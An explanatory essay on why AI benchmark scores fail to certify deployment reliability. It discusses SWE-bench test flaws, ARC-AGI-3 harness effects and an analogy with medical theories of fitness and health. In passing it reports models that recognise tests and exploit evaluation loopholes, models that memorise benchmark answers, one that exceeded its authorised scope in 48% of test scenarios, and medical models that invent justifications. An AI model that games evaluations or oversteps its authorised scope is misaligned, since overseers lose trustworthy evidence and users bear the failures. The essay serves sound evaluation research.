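# Whether Capability Benchmark Scores Measure Reliability for Safe AI Deployment

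## What does a benchmark score report, and what must a deployer know?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The tasks can be exam questions, bugs from real software projects or small puzzle games. A tester runs a system on all of them and applies the rule to get a score, usually a single percentage.

Developers lead product launches with benchmark scores, and regulators have started to rely on them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists several provisions of the European Union's AI Act that give benchmarks a role, including the rules on accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems. The same researchers, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks. The criticisms include careless data collection, leaked test questions, and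 testing a system only once and in isolation, even though in use it will interact with people and other software.

A deployer, the person or organization that puts an AI system to use, needs to know how often the system will fail in that use, how badly, and under what conditions. Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) to handle the 10,000 refund requests it gets each day. If the agent scored 95% on a customer-service benchmark and were equally accurate on the shop's requests, it would get 500 of them wrong every day.

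That number is already less reassuring than 95%, and the shop can't count on it, because the real figure might be 50 or 2,000. The score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. An agent fails the task if it gives up and passes the customer to a human clerk, which takes a few minutes of somebody's time, and it also fails if it pays a fraudster, which loses the shop money.

### Two things called reliability

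A score summarises *performance*, which is what a system did on a particular occasion. *Capability* is what the system can do under suitable conditions, and people can only infer it from performance. *Reliability* is how dependably a system does what its users require, over repeated use and under stated conditions. For a deployer, the relevant conditions are the *operating conditions*: the users, inputs, tools, permissions and surroundings of the real job. In a test, many of these conditions are set by the *harness*, the software around the model that provides its tools and memory and sets how many attempts it gets.

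"Reliability" also has an older meaning in the theory of testing, where a reliable test gives the same result when repeated. This is measurement reliability, and it is a property of the test. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses every refund on a sale item. It will fail the same benchmark tasks each time it is tested, so its score will hardly change. The test then has high measurement reliability, even though the agent still wrongly refuses customers who return sale items.

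*Validity* is whether the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. The same 95% score might be good evidence that this year's agent beats last year's but poor evidence that the shop can let it manage the refund budget unsupervised.

A little algebra helps here. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, start from classical test theory, a model of human exams from the early twentieth century. It treats an observed score φ as a true score θ plus a random error ε:

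φ = θ + ε

The error averages out to zero and has nothing to do with ability. A pupil loses a mark to tiredness today and gains one by a lucky guess tomorrow, and over many sittings the average closes in on θ. Most AI benchmarks simply average the right answers, which, as Jo and Wilson point out, takes this model for granted. They think something like the following is more realistic for an AI system's result on test item *i*:

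φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here s is a shift due to the wording of the item, r is a shift due to settings such as the amount of randomness in the model's word choice, and g is a shift due to the surrounding context, such as the operator's standing instructions. Repetition shrinks only ε. If the tester keeps the wording, settings and context the same, the other shifts also stay the same, so a benchmark can give very stable results that are all off by the same amount.

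### From the score to the decision

To get from the benchmark to a decision, the shop has to believe four things, each of which goes beyond the one before it:

1. The agent solved 95% of the benchmark's tasks, in that harness, on that occasion.
2. The agent can handle refund requests.
3. The agent will handle them dependably in this shop, with these customers, tools and permissions.
4. The failures that remain will do no more harm than the shop and its customers can accept.

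Even the score rests on the assumption that the scoring rule correctly distinguishes good work from bad. Inferring a capability from the score also requires that the benchmark's tasks resemble refund work, that the agent solved them by skill rather than from memory of the answers, and that the harness neither kept the agent from using that skill nor made up for a lack of it.

Inferring reliability in the shop from capability on a test assumes that the shop's cases resemble the test's. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* when statistics supports this inference. If the test cases are a random sample from the population the system will later meet, and nobody used them to choose or tune the system, then its success rate on a large test will probably be close to its later accuracy. Without those conditions there is no such guarantee. A public benchmark is rarely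 a random sample of one shop's customers, and those customers change. A new product line brings new complaints, and fraudsters look for requests that fool the agent. The agent's leniency about late returns may also encourage people to return things late. Grote and colleagues call this effect, in which using a model changes the population it works on, performativity.

A system that copes with hard cases cannot yet be trusted with easy ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged". These systems answer expert questions in mathematics and science, but struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Their difficulty recovering from errors should concern anyone who plans to have a system run a refund desk.

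To judge whether a system's reliability keeps harm acceptable, a deployer must know how much harm each kind of failure does, who bears it, and whether anyone will notice in time. Suppose that 490 of the 500 daily failures end with a human clerk, at $5 each, and the other 10 send $1,000 each to a fraudster. The clerks cost $2,450 a day and the fraud costs $10,000. If the proportions were reversed, the daily total would be about $490,000 with the same benchmark score of 95%.

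Of these inferences, the one from score to capability looks the safest. Two cases from 2026 show how much can go wrong even there.

### Broken tests and remembered answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. An AI system gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code, which must pass hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and remove the defective ones. Developers reported their scores on it for a year and a half, until OpenAI recommended in February 2026 that they stop.

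OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was a test that only a particular way of writing the fix could pass. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One such problem came from a code change that fixed three separate issues, and the tests check all three even though the description mentions only one.

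The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI picked because a good model kept failing them, and broken tests would be more common among such problems. Even if the other 362 problems have no flaws, 82 of the 500, or 16.4%, are flawed. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would therefore score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. This close to the ceiling, a gain of a point or two might come from better programming or from finding some other way to pass the broken tests.

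A model that had already seen the answers could pass the broken tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement does not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history. OpenAI then used another model, GPT-5, to check whether GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized parts of the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

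The flawed tests lowered scores and the leaked answers raised them, so nobody can tell from the percentage which effect was larger. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less leakage. That benchmark also seems flawed. According to the news aggregator NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI later found serious faults in roughly 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

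### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

Suppose that the tests are sound and nobody has leaked the answers. The harness can still move the score a long way.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

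In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the model's context window. The two headline numbers also use different reasoning effort settings, "max" for the first and "high" for the second. With both at "max", the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so nearly all of the gap remains. Scores vary far less across effort settings in the Provider Adapter harness (96.7% to 99.9%) than in the Standard harness (17.5% to 62.7%).

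OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so it had to figure out the game again each turn, and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that changing both behaviors raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In Jo and Wilson's formula, the change is in g(c), the context, and no number of repeat runs in the official harness would have revealed it.

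OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the benchmark as saturated at 99.9%. People then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how this comparison spread, and TNW's own launch coverage had made it too. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement.

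The two scores measure different combinations of model and software. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter as a way to see how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT and Codex use those features. The higher score is therefore more relevant to a shop that builds its agent the same way, while a shop whose software discards the model's reasoning between steps has built something closer to the Standard harness. Neither score measures how well an agent handles refunds. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic, closed-ended rules and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

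### What it takes to have a capability

A single success does little to show that a system can do a task. A program that picks every word at random can't prove theorems, even though it will, extremely rarely, print a correct proof.

Regular success is better evidence, but it can also mislead. A man who has memorised the labels of the vases in a test can sort genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, yet be unable to judge a new one. The models that remembered SWE-bench repairs have much the same problem. Failure can also hide ability. An expert may misjudge a vase in bad light, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed at games when it could not retain its own reasoning.

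Philosophers have long analysed human ability by saying that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Some have applied this analysis to AI models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions (a prompt, a harness, some settings), its attempts reliably succeed across many instances of the task. An output counts as an attempt if that is the best explanation of it.

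"Attempt" here implies nothing about will or intention. One test of whether an output is an attempt at addition is to vary the input. The output should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the phrasing does. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The model answers 57, which is correct. If the user changes the 23 to 24, the model still answers 57, so its first answer was not an attempt at addition. To evaluate a capability on this account, a tester discards the non-attempts and measures how regularly the attempts succeed.

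The account seems right to me-free common sense about luck and memory, and it puts some reliability into the very idea of a capability.

A model that succeeds only occasionally, or only from memory, does not yet have the capability. Some technical definitions also require more than occasional success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a set threshold, which excludes lucky guesses. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test cases. It treats a single failure as an observation, since the cause may be an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer.

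A deployer needs more reliability than the conditional account requires. That account requires success only in *some* set of conditions, but the shop needs the agent to succeed in the shop's own conditions. The account also excludes non-attempts, which the shop can't do. Suppose that on 300 of the 10,000 requests the agent recites the returns policy instead of trying to settle the refund, and on another 200 it tries and gets the refund wrong. It succeeded in 9,500 of its 9,700 attempts, or 97.9%, but 500 customers still don't have a proper answer.

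A defender of the account can reply that it also covers narrower abilities, such as handling the shop's own requests under the shop's conditions. This is a good reply, but it means that the shop needs evidence about its own conditions, which a general benchmark does not contain. Measures over repeated runs and trials with real users come closer to providing that evidence.

### What could it do, and what will it do?

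Asking what an AI system "can" do may mean either of two safety questions. Someone who worries that a system might help to build a weapon wants to know what it could do at most, in the hands of a skilled person with good tools and many attempts. In that case, even one success may be unacceptable. The shop wants to know what its agent will do in ordinary use.

To find the most that a system could do, a tester should look for the best prompt and harness, because a low score from a poor harness is falsely reassuring about what the system could do. To find out what the system will do in the shop, the tester should instead use the shop's own harness, because a high score from a better one would overstate how well the system will perform there.

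Training can reduce a model's tendency to do something without removing its capability to do it. For example, developers commonly train models on human ratings of their answers, which makes the models much less likely to produce hate speech, but the right prompt can often still elicit it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes a test of tendency, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, and Astra 0%. OpenAI was testing its own model, and the result covers only Astra's behaviour in those scenarios. It does not show that Astra is unable to exceed its scope, or that it would stay within bounds on a refund desk.

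Both questions are harder to answer if models behave differently when tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only there.

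### A compass and a certificate

Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that critics and defenders of benchmarks mostly talk past each other because they have different uses of the same score in mind. A researcher uses a benchmark as a compass, to see whether a change improved the system, while a regulator or buyer wants a certificate, a score whose absolute level justifies trust. A benchmark can show that a system has improved without showing that it can be trusted.

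In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image recognition benchmarks. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. The old scores were still reliable for picking the better of two systems, but they badly understated the error rate on new images.

Koyejo cautions that the new images came from the same kind of task, and that rankings can break down under other pressures, such as when some developers train towards the test more than others do. Leaked answers, like those in SWE-bench, could also disrupt rankings. A benchmark can no longer rank systems reliably once they all score near the top, a problem known as saturation, although a judge may still learn something from the full record of a run. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found signs of capability throughout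 such records and, in some domains, in the model's reasoning and tool use.

Koyejo's argument is strongest on who is harmed by a mistake. A developer who misreads a score while using it to guide development wastes their own training run. But when a system is certified before it is ready, the harm falls largely on people who had no part in the measurement, such as the customers in the refund example.

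The shop can at least run a small pilot, watch what happens and switch the agent off. A regulator often has to decide without a trial, and companies will optimise for whatever score its rule specifies. It therefore needs better evidence than the shop does but has fewer ways to get it. Certificates of this kind exist in narrow fields such as medical devices and aviation, but Koyejo thinks we mostly don't yet know how to build one for open-ended AI systems.

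## How does medicine separate fitness from health?

Maffetone and Laursen (2016) argue in *Athletes* that far too many athletes are fit but unhealthy. They distinguish between two words that mean much the same thing in everyday speech. They define fitness as the ability to perform a specific physical task, such as running a marathon, and health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, in which all the systems of the body (nervous, hormonal, immune, digestive and so on) work in harmony.

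Their main example is overtraining syndrome, a range of complaints that athletes can develop when they train harder than their bodies can handle. It may include sore muscles, hormone imbalances, frequent infections, insomnia and depression. Performance may also fall, so a coach who tracks only times may eventually notice the problem, but the athlete may keep winning until then.

The paper is an opinion piece by Maffetone, a clinician and coach, and Laursen, a sports physiologist. They put much of the blame on intense training and refined carbohydrates, and they call the number of injured athletes alarmingly high without giving a figure. Readers can doubt these claims and still accept the distinction between fitness and health, because one runner with a thyroid disease and an excellent marathon time is enough to show it.

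The idea is much older than sports science. *Health and Athletics*, an 1898 article from the St. James Gazette, describes men who can lift tremendous weights and are nevertheless "absolutely delicate". It too describes health as harmony among the parts of the body, and adds that this harmony lets a healthy man withstand all but a great shock and recover quickly. He goes to bed with a slight cold and wakes up well. The university oarsman, according to the article, looks hardened to any weather, but trifling illnesses keep laying him up. It adds that a trained runner can lose months to a sprained ankle, when an ordinary man loses a few weeks.

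The article is poor evidence about oarsmen, because the writer recalls athletes who died young without asking how many other men did. But it does suggest that we can tell health from fitness by seeing what happens when something goes wrong, since the delicate athlete and the healthy man look the same on an ordinary day.

### Three meanings of "fit"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "fit", which has at least three meanings in medicine and biology.

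In sports medicine, fitness refers to performance. Ortega, Cadenas-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Fitness and Fatness as Health Markers through the Lifespan*, define it as a set of attributes related to a person's ability to perform activities that require aerobic capacity, endurance, strength or flexibility. The usual laboratory test measures fitness by having someone run or cycle at increasing intensity until they reach their maximum oxygen consumption, expressed in millilitres per minute per kilogram of body weight.

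"Fit" can also mean well adapted to one's surroundings. The physician J. A. Ryle described a Durham coal miner who was small and stocky after a childhood of poor food and an adolescence of hard labour. Ryle thought the miner was probably better adapted to underground work than a taller, more robust candidate for the London police.

Darwinian fitness is success in passing on one's genes. *Health and Functional Efficiency* (Hausman, 2014) gives the example of a prairie dog that calls out a warning when a predator comes near. The call puts its life at risk but helps its relatives, who carry many of the same genes. There is nothing wrong with this prairie dog, even though it would live longer if it kept quiet.

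A celibate monk who runs marathons is physically fit, but he has no Darwinian fitness unless he has helped his relatives raise children. Physical fitness also depends on the task. A miner might lose a footrace to a police candidate but be able to dig coal for longer.

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) argues that health is neither of the biological kinds of fitness. It isn't Darwinian fitness, because parents do not get healthier with each child. It isn't adaptation to an environment either, although several medical writers had identified the two. The miner's body may suit the pit partly because of what disease and hunger did to it, and Boorse remarks that miners would have good reason to object if a condition stopped being a disease whenever it helped somebody at work. Cowpox protected people against smallpox, and short sight can keep a man out of the infantry, but both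 are still diseases because doctors classify types of condition, regardless of where a patient lives or what he does for a living.

### Every part in working order

Boorse starts from an old medical axiom, that health is the absence of disease. He uses "disease" broadly enough to include injuries, since otherwise a man could be perfectly healthy and dead. He then has to say what a disease is without mentioning health, and does so in four steps:

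1. Choose a comparison group of organisms with the same basic design, which for humans means people of one sex in one age group.
2. Find out what each part of the body typically contributes to survival and reproduction in that group. The heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping contributes.
3. A person is healthy if every part is ready to do all its normal jobs, on the occasions when they typically arise, about as efficiently as is typical for the group or better.
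4. A disease is an internal state that pushes at least one of these abilities below the typical level.

The word "ready" in the third step matters because a haemophiliac who never gets a cut still has a disease, since his blood would not clot properly if he were cut. The words "or better" keep a distance runner's unusually powerful heart from counting as an illness.

It also matters that the definition applies to every part of the body. Boorse imagines a man who can't lift a heavy weight. He might be an ordinary man, or a very strong man with Addison's disease, in which the adrenal glands produce too little of their hormones. The two perform equally, but only the second is ill. Boorse says his account makes health independent of "gross output", meaning what the body as a whole manages to do. He also admits that the difference is often hard to detect in practice, because doctors have to rely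 so much on gross output.

Suppose a champion rower has an undetected heart fault. It has never made her lose a race, but if she trains hard with a fever, her heart may beat irregularly. On Boorse's definition, she has a disease if the fault makes some part of her heart work less efficiently than is typical for women her age, however well she races.

The case is less clear if every part of her heart works normally on typical occasions and fails only in an emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* describes an objection of this kind by the philosopher Elselijn Kingma. Organs also have to cope with rare crises, and Kingma argues that a standard based on what is statistically usual can't account for how they function in those crises. If Boorse makes the standard depend on the situation, it would wrongly count a liver as healthy after a paracetamol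 overdose, because reduced function is the usual response to an overdose.

Hausman's answer is to ask what an organ could do, and not just what it is doing now. If the victim of a poisoning sat down to a large, wholesome meal, she would digest it much less well than other people would. Hausman compares capacities by how likely they make it that a system reaches its goal. Let C and C′ be two sets of capacities that a heart might have, S the system it belongs to, G that system's goal and E a relevant environment. If the other parts of the body are working adequately, C has the greater functional efficiency when

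P(S achieves G | C, E) > P(S achieves G | C′, E)

To judge an organ's capacity, a physiologist has to consider how it would work in the circumstances it might face. The rower's heart may have performed as well as a sound one in every race so far and still have a lower functional efficiency. Suppose she trains with a fever three days a year, and her heart has a 1% chance of failing each time. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 years is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

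Hausman cares less than Boorse about where health ends and disease begins. If hip pain stops George after a couple of blocks, while Peter can walk for miles but can't jog, then Peter's hip is healthier than George's wherever we draw that line.

Hausman also gives statistics a smaller role, which helps with a well-known weakness in Boorse's account. If an epidemic or a poison damaged nearly everybody, the damage would become typical, so by the four steps above it would no longer be a disease. Boorse therefore adds a clause that counts any limitation caused by environmental agents as a disease, which covers tooth decay and polluted lungs. He accepts that a genetic disease could then never be universal. Hausman thinks that if perfect teeth are readily attainable, they set the standard for healthy teeth even if they are rare, and that severe diarrhoea is pathological however many people have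 it.

Boorse has a good argument that fitness is distinct from health rather than the upper end of the same scale, so an Olympic athlete need not be healthier than the rest of us. Treatments for disease all move the body towards normal functioning, but improvements beyond that point go in different directions. Nobody can become both the best sprinter and the best weightlifter their genes allow, and we can't tell from physiology which of the two would be healthier. He accepts that for most people an exercise programme improves all functions about equally, and he is willing to call that a gain in health.

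### Goals and happiness

Boorse wanted a definition of health free of value judgements. *Understanding the Concept of Health* (Nordenfelt, 2007) describes this as the view that health and disease are descriptive concepts, like atom, metal and rain. By contrast, Nordenfelt considers a person healthy if she is able, in standard circumstances, to reach her vital goals, which are those she must reach to be minimally happy in the long run. They include food, shelter, some economic security and some pleasures of the mind and of movement. Nobody has to set these goals consciously, so babies and people with dementia have them too.

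If the rower can do all this, she is healthy despite the fault in her heart, at least for now. *Health, Illness and Disease* explains how the fault can still count as a disease under the theory. A disease *tends* to reduce health, but some diseases disappear before they affect the person as a whole, and others stay latent. This seems a reasonable description of her life today. It is less helpful to a doctor deciding whether she should race on Saturday, although the doctor could argue that a heart likely to fail by 40 already puts her long-term happiness at risk.

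The theory also has trouble with the opposite case, a healthy athlete who can't achieve her ambitions. Schramme (2007), in *A qualified defence of a naturalist theory of health*, uses such a case to argue that Nordenfelt counts too many things as ill health. A high jumper can't be happy unless she reaches an Olympic final, but she always falls a few centimetres short. If the final is one of her vital goals, the theory counts her as unhealthy, though no doctor could find anything wrong with her. Schramme worries that such a demanding ideal would turn ordinary disappointments into medical problems.

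Nordenfelt's defenders can reply that the happiness in question is minimal, and that people can have it without an Olympic final. That is probably right for most athletes, but it requires somebody to decide which goals count. Venkatapuram (2012), in *Health, Vital Goals, and Central Human Capabilities*, accepts this and argues that ethical reasoning should decide. He replaces Nordenfelt's vital goals with a set of basic activities that belong to a life of equal human dignity. An Olympic final is presumably not among them. But the rower can still manage the basic activities, so the fault in her heart is still hard to account for under this kind of theory.

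Hundertmark (2026), in *What Health Is*, objects that the abilities people need for happiness depend too much on where they live and what help they get. Someone can be happy with a serious impairment if the right support is in place. In a catastrophe, perhaps nobody could reach even minimal happiness, but it would be odd to conclude that everybody was ill. Nordenfelt specifies "standard circumstances" to prevent this, but then each society has to decide what is standard.

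### Coping with the unexpected

The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem viewed health much as the 1898 article did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a healthy organism is flexible. It tolerates what its environment does to it, adapts to new situations and has energy and daring in reserve. In this sense the rower is less healthy than she looks, because a fever that a teammate could train through might kill her. She may not feel that anything is wrong, since people can be entirely at ease in an unhealthy body.

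Canguilhem did not think physiology could measure this flexibility, so a doctor can do little to assess it except wait and see how the patient gets through the next illness. An account based on tolerance also needs some way of saying which conditions a body ought to be able to handle. Boorse tells the story that Lucrezia Borgia took gradually increasing doses of arsenic until she could eat the same poisoned dinner as her enemies. She could then survive something that would kill almost anyone else, but Boorse denies that the tolerance was in itself a gain in health, and it does seem more like special equipment.

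Hundertmark proposes to take the standard for health from the organism's own design. He compares the organism to a coffee machine, which is in its design state when the switch, the heating element and every other part with a function are in full working order. On his Blueprint View, an organism is completely healthy if it has at least the abilities it would have in its design state. Since organisms have no designer, the function of each part depends on what selection favoured it for, mainly through evolution but also, in the brain and the immune system, during the individual's life.

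A man with a broken leg is unhealthy because he could walk if the leg were working as it should. An introvert may be worse at parties than most people and still be healthy, since no part of him has failed. Unlike Boorse, Hundertmark doesn't need to compare either man with a group, so an epidemic that harmed everybody would not change what counts as health.

His account of a fully functional part is the most useful for the rower's case. Such a part must do its job reliably, efficiently and at the right times. A heart that pumps unreliably is defective, and so is one that pumps reliably but uses several times the usual energy. A pineal gland that releases large amounts of the sleep hormone melatonin at all hours does its job, but at the wrong times. The rower's heart pumps well in every race, but it is not fully functional if it is liable to stop pumping well under a strain that a sound heart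 would withstand.

The defect makes her less than completely healthy only if it also limits what she can do, and so far she has done everything she tried. Hundertmark answers that abilities come in degrees, and that one way to have less of an ability is to succeed less reliably. He uses this to explain why a tumour without symptoms already impairs health, since it makes a person less able to carry out long-term plans, such as seeing her children grow up.

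On the Blueprint View, a risk reduces health only if it comes from a defect. Having an appendix carries a risk of appendicitis, but a body in its design state would have an appendix too, with the same risk, so that risk doesn't reduce health. This fits Boorse's point that the appendix is not itself a disease. If a defect made no difference to any ability, Hundertmark would call its owner completely healthy, though doctors might still want to monitor her.

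### A proposal to redefine fitness

So far fitness has meant athletic performance, as Maffetone and Laursen use the word. Balague, San Gabriel and Hristovski (2025) think this is too narrow. In *Redefining Health-Related Fitness*, they propose defining health-related fitness as the "adaptive ability to foster survival possibilities", which would include mental, emotional and social abilities as well as physical ones.

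Balague and colleagues point out that men tend to outperform women of the same age and level of training on the usual measures of strength, speed and endurance, yet women live longer. Girls born prematurely are more likely to survive than boys, and women have outlived men even in severe famines. If fitness has anything to do with survival, those measures must be incomplete. They suggest that fitness also includes stronger immune responses, more efficient energy storage and better social skills. By their definition, a person with a disability can be fit if she copes well with the life she has.

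Men and women differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show that strength and endurance matter little for survival. Among men, or among women, the stronger may still live longer. Balague and colleagues also move rather quickly between a long life and biological fitness. Fitness for a species includes reproduction, so women's long lives after menopause need explaining, and one hypothesis is that grandmothers help to raise their grandchildren. Balague and colleagues note that women spend more years in poor health than men, so even survival is an imperfect guide to health.

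The new definition is also close to what Canguilhem and the writer of 1898 meant by health. On this definition, the rower would be less fit than her medals suggest, and "fit but unhealthy" would describe very few people. Coaches would still want to know who can row two kilometres fastest, and would need another word for that ability. Balague and colleagues suggest measuring fitness, as they define it, with entropy-based measures of how well a person makes up for a loss in one area with strengths in another, but they say researchers still have to develop these measures.

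### What a fitness test predicts

Fitness in the old, narrow sense is easy to measure and helps predict people's future health. Ortega and colleagues describe studies in which researchers followed more than a million Swedish male adolescents for roughly 35 years. Those with low cardiorespiratory fitness, the capacity of the heart and lungs to sustain exercise, were more likely to develop high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or heart disease, have a stroke, or die during the study. Boys in the weakest tenth on tests of grip and leg strength also had a higher risk of dying early.

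Another review by the same group covers 9,280 children and adolescents in 14 countries. Boys whose maximum oxygen consumption was below 41.8 millilitres per kilogram per minute had 5.7 times the odds of showing risk factors for cardiovascular disease. For girls the threshold was 34.6, and the odds were 3.6 times as high.

Fitness and health are understandably connected, because a hard run tests the heart, lungs, blood and muscles, and serious trouble in any of them will usually slow a person down. But exercise habits and inherited traits affect both fitness and disease, so part of the connection may not come from fitness preventing disease. Ortega and colleagues want trials to test whether improving young people's fitness improves their health. These figures also concern the dangers of being unfit, and don't show that a champion is healthier than someone who jogs twice a week.

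A measure can predict an outcome well even if it describes the body poorly. Body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height, doesn't distinguish fat from muscle. Yet in a study of more than 30,000 people, Ortega and colleagues found that a very high body mass index predicted death from cardiovascular disease better than an accurate measurement of body fat did, the opposite of what they expected. Their explanation is that a very large amount of muscle and other lean tissue also seems to strain the heart, and body mass index includes that weight.

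So fitness can predict health even if the two are different kinds of thing. Suppose that 1% of fit young adults and 4% of unfit ones have a hidden heart defect. A health service with money to scan only some of them should start with the unfit, where it will find four times as many defects per thousand scans. It will still miss the defect in ten of every thousand fit people it doesn't scan, and the rower may be one of them. Her race results are a reason to think her heart is probably sound before anyone examines her, but they are no reason to doubt a defect that a scan has found.

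## Does the distinction between fitness and health fit AI systems?

A benchmark score is much like a race time. It records how well a system performed one kind of task, and it can be excellent even when something is wrong with the system. Reliability is more like health, because it depends on how the whole system copes with varied demands, including some it hasn't yet faced.

Suppose the shop's refund agent has a fault that makes it pay again when the bank is slow to confirm a payment. The benchmark includes no slow confirmations, so the agent still scores 95%. Like Boorse's haemophiliac who never gets a cut, the agent has a fault that does no harm until something triggers it, in this case a slow confirmation.

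Tests of medical AI have found real cases of this kind. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes models with similar leaderboard scores that responded very differently when testers withheld part of the input, changed its format or swapped the images. Some models invented justifications for their answers, and others had relied on shortcuts in the question format.

Writing about AI already uses the word "fitness" in a different sense. Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in government*, call a system operationally fit if it meets the standards for its construction and functioning and can be expected to outperform others at a task. They compare this to Darwinian fitness because designers also produce variants and test which ones survive. Their concept combines sound construction with task performance, which Maffetone and Laursen want to keep separate.

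The comparison with athletes works well as a warning against inferring soundness from a score. It is less clear that an AI system can have anything like health. A human body has a design typical of its species, its health is good for the person, doctors can examine its organs, and it remains the same body for life. Each of these is doubtful for an AI model.

### What is normal for a model?

Boorse judges an organ by what is typical for a comparison group, and Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, asks what makes such a group the right one. Damaged livers are typical in a group of unusually heavy drinkers, so by Boorse's definition those livers would be healthy. Boorse can't exclude the group on the grounds that its members are ill, because he uses comparison groups to define illness.

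Boorse defines a proper group as a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design. Kingma doesn't think this definition helps. Diseases occur in nature too, and short sight is far more common among humans than queens are among bees. People with the same genetic syndrome can be as uniform as people of the same sex, and the syndrome is just as genetic as sex is.

Kingma concludes that choosing the groups is a value judgement. On Boorse's theory homosexuality is a disease, but it becomes a normal condition if we add sexual orientation to the list of groups. Boorse could reply that his groups are the ones relevant to health, and that other groups would define some other concept. Kingma accepts this, but then the theory presupposes what it was supposed to establish. She thinks Boorse can still make the more modest claim that once somebody has fixed the groups, the facts determine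 who is healthy.

AI systems don't have even a disputed traditional list of comparison groups. The shop could compare its agent with models of the same size, with other customer-service agents, or with last year's version. If most agents today will pay anyone who claims to be the manager, then falling for this trick is typical, and an agent that falls for it counts as healthy.

Jeong (2026) ran into this problem in *Model Medicine* when recording the internal activity of three small open models as they processed the same prompts. Google's Gemma spread its activity evenly over its layers, while Meta's Llama concentrated nearly all of its activity in two components at the start. Llama looks diseased if Gemma is the standard, and Gemma looks wasteful if Llama is. Jeong's solution is to compare a model with itself, for instance before and after further training. This is a good way to detect changes,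 but it would miss an agent that has been paying twice since its first day, because that is normal for the agent.

Hundertmark's account, which takes the standard from an organism's design, doesn't clearly suit AI better, even though AI systems have designers. Developers don't design a model's behaviour part by part. They train it, and training selects for whatever earns reward. If the training rewarded satisfied customers, it may have selected for a tendency to pay everyone who complains. The agent that pays fraudsters would then be working properly by Hundertmark's standard.

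Taking the norm from the intended use seems more promising. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, borrow a distinction from the philosophy of technology between a tool's effect function and its purpose function. An electric screwdriver's effect function is to turn screws, and its purpose function might be to hang a painting. A machine learning system's effect function is usually to predict or classify something, and people then use the output for a further purpose.

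A system can predict outcomes well and be useless for deciding what to do. Ratti and Zuchowski discuss a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die. This matched the records it learned from, because hospitals treat such patients aggressively. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed a bed would have turned away people who survive only because they are admitted.

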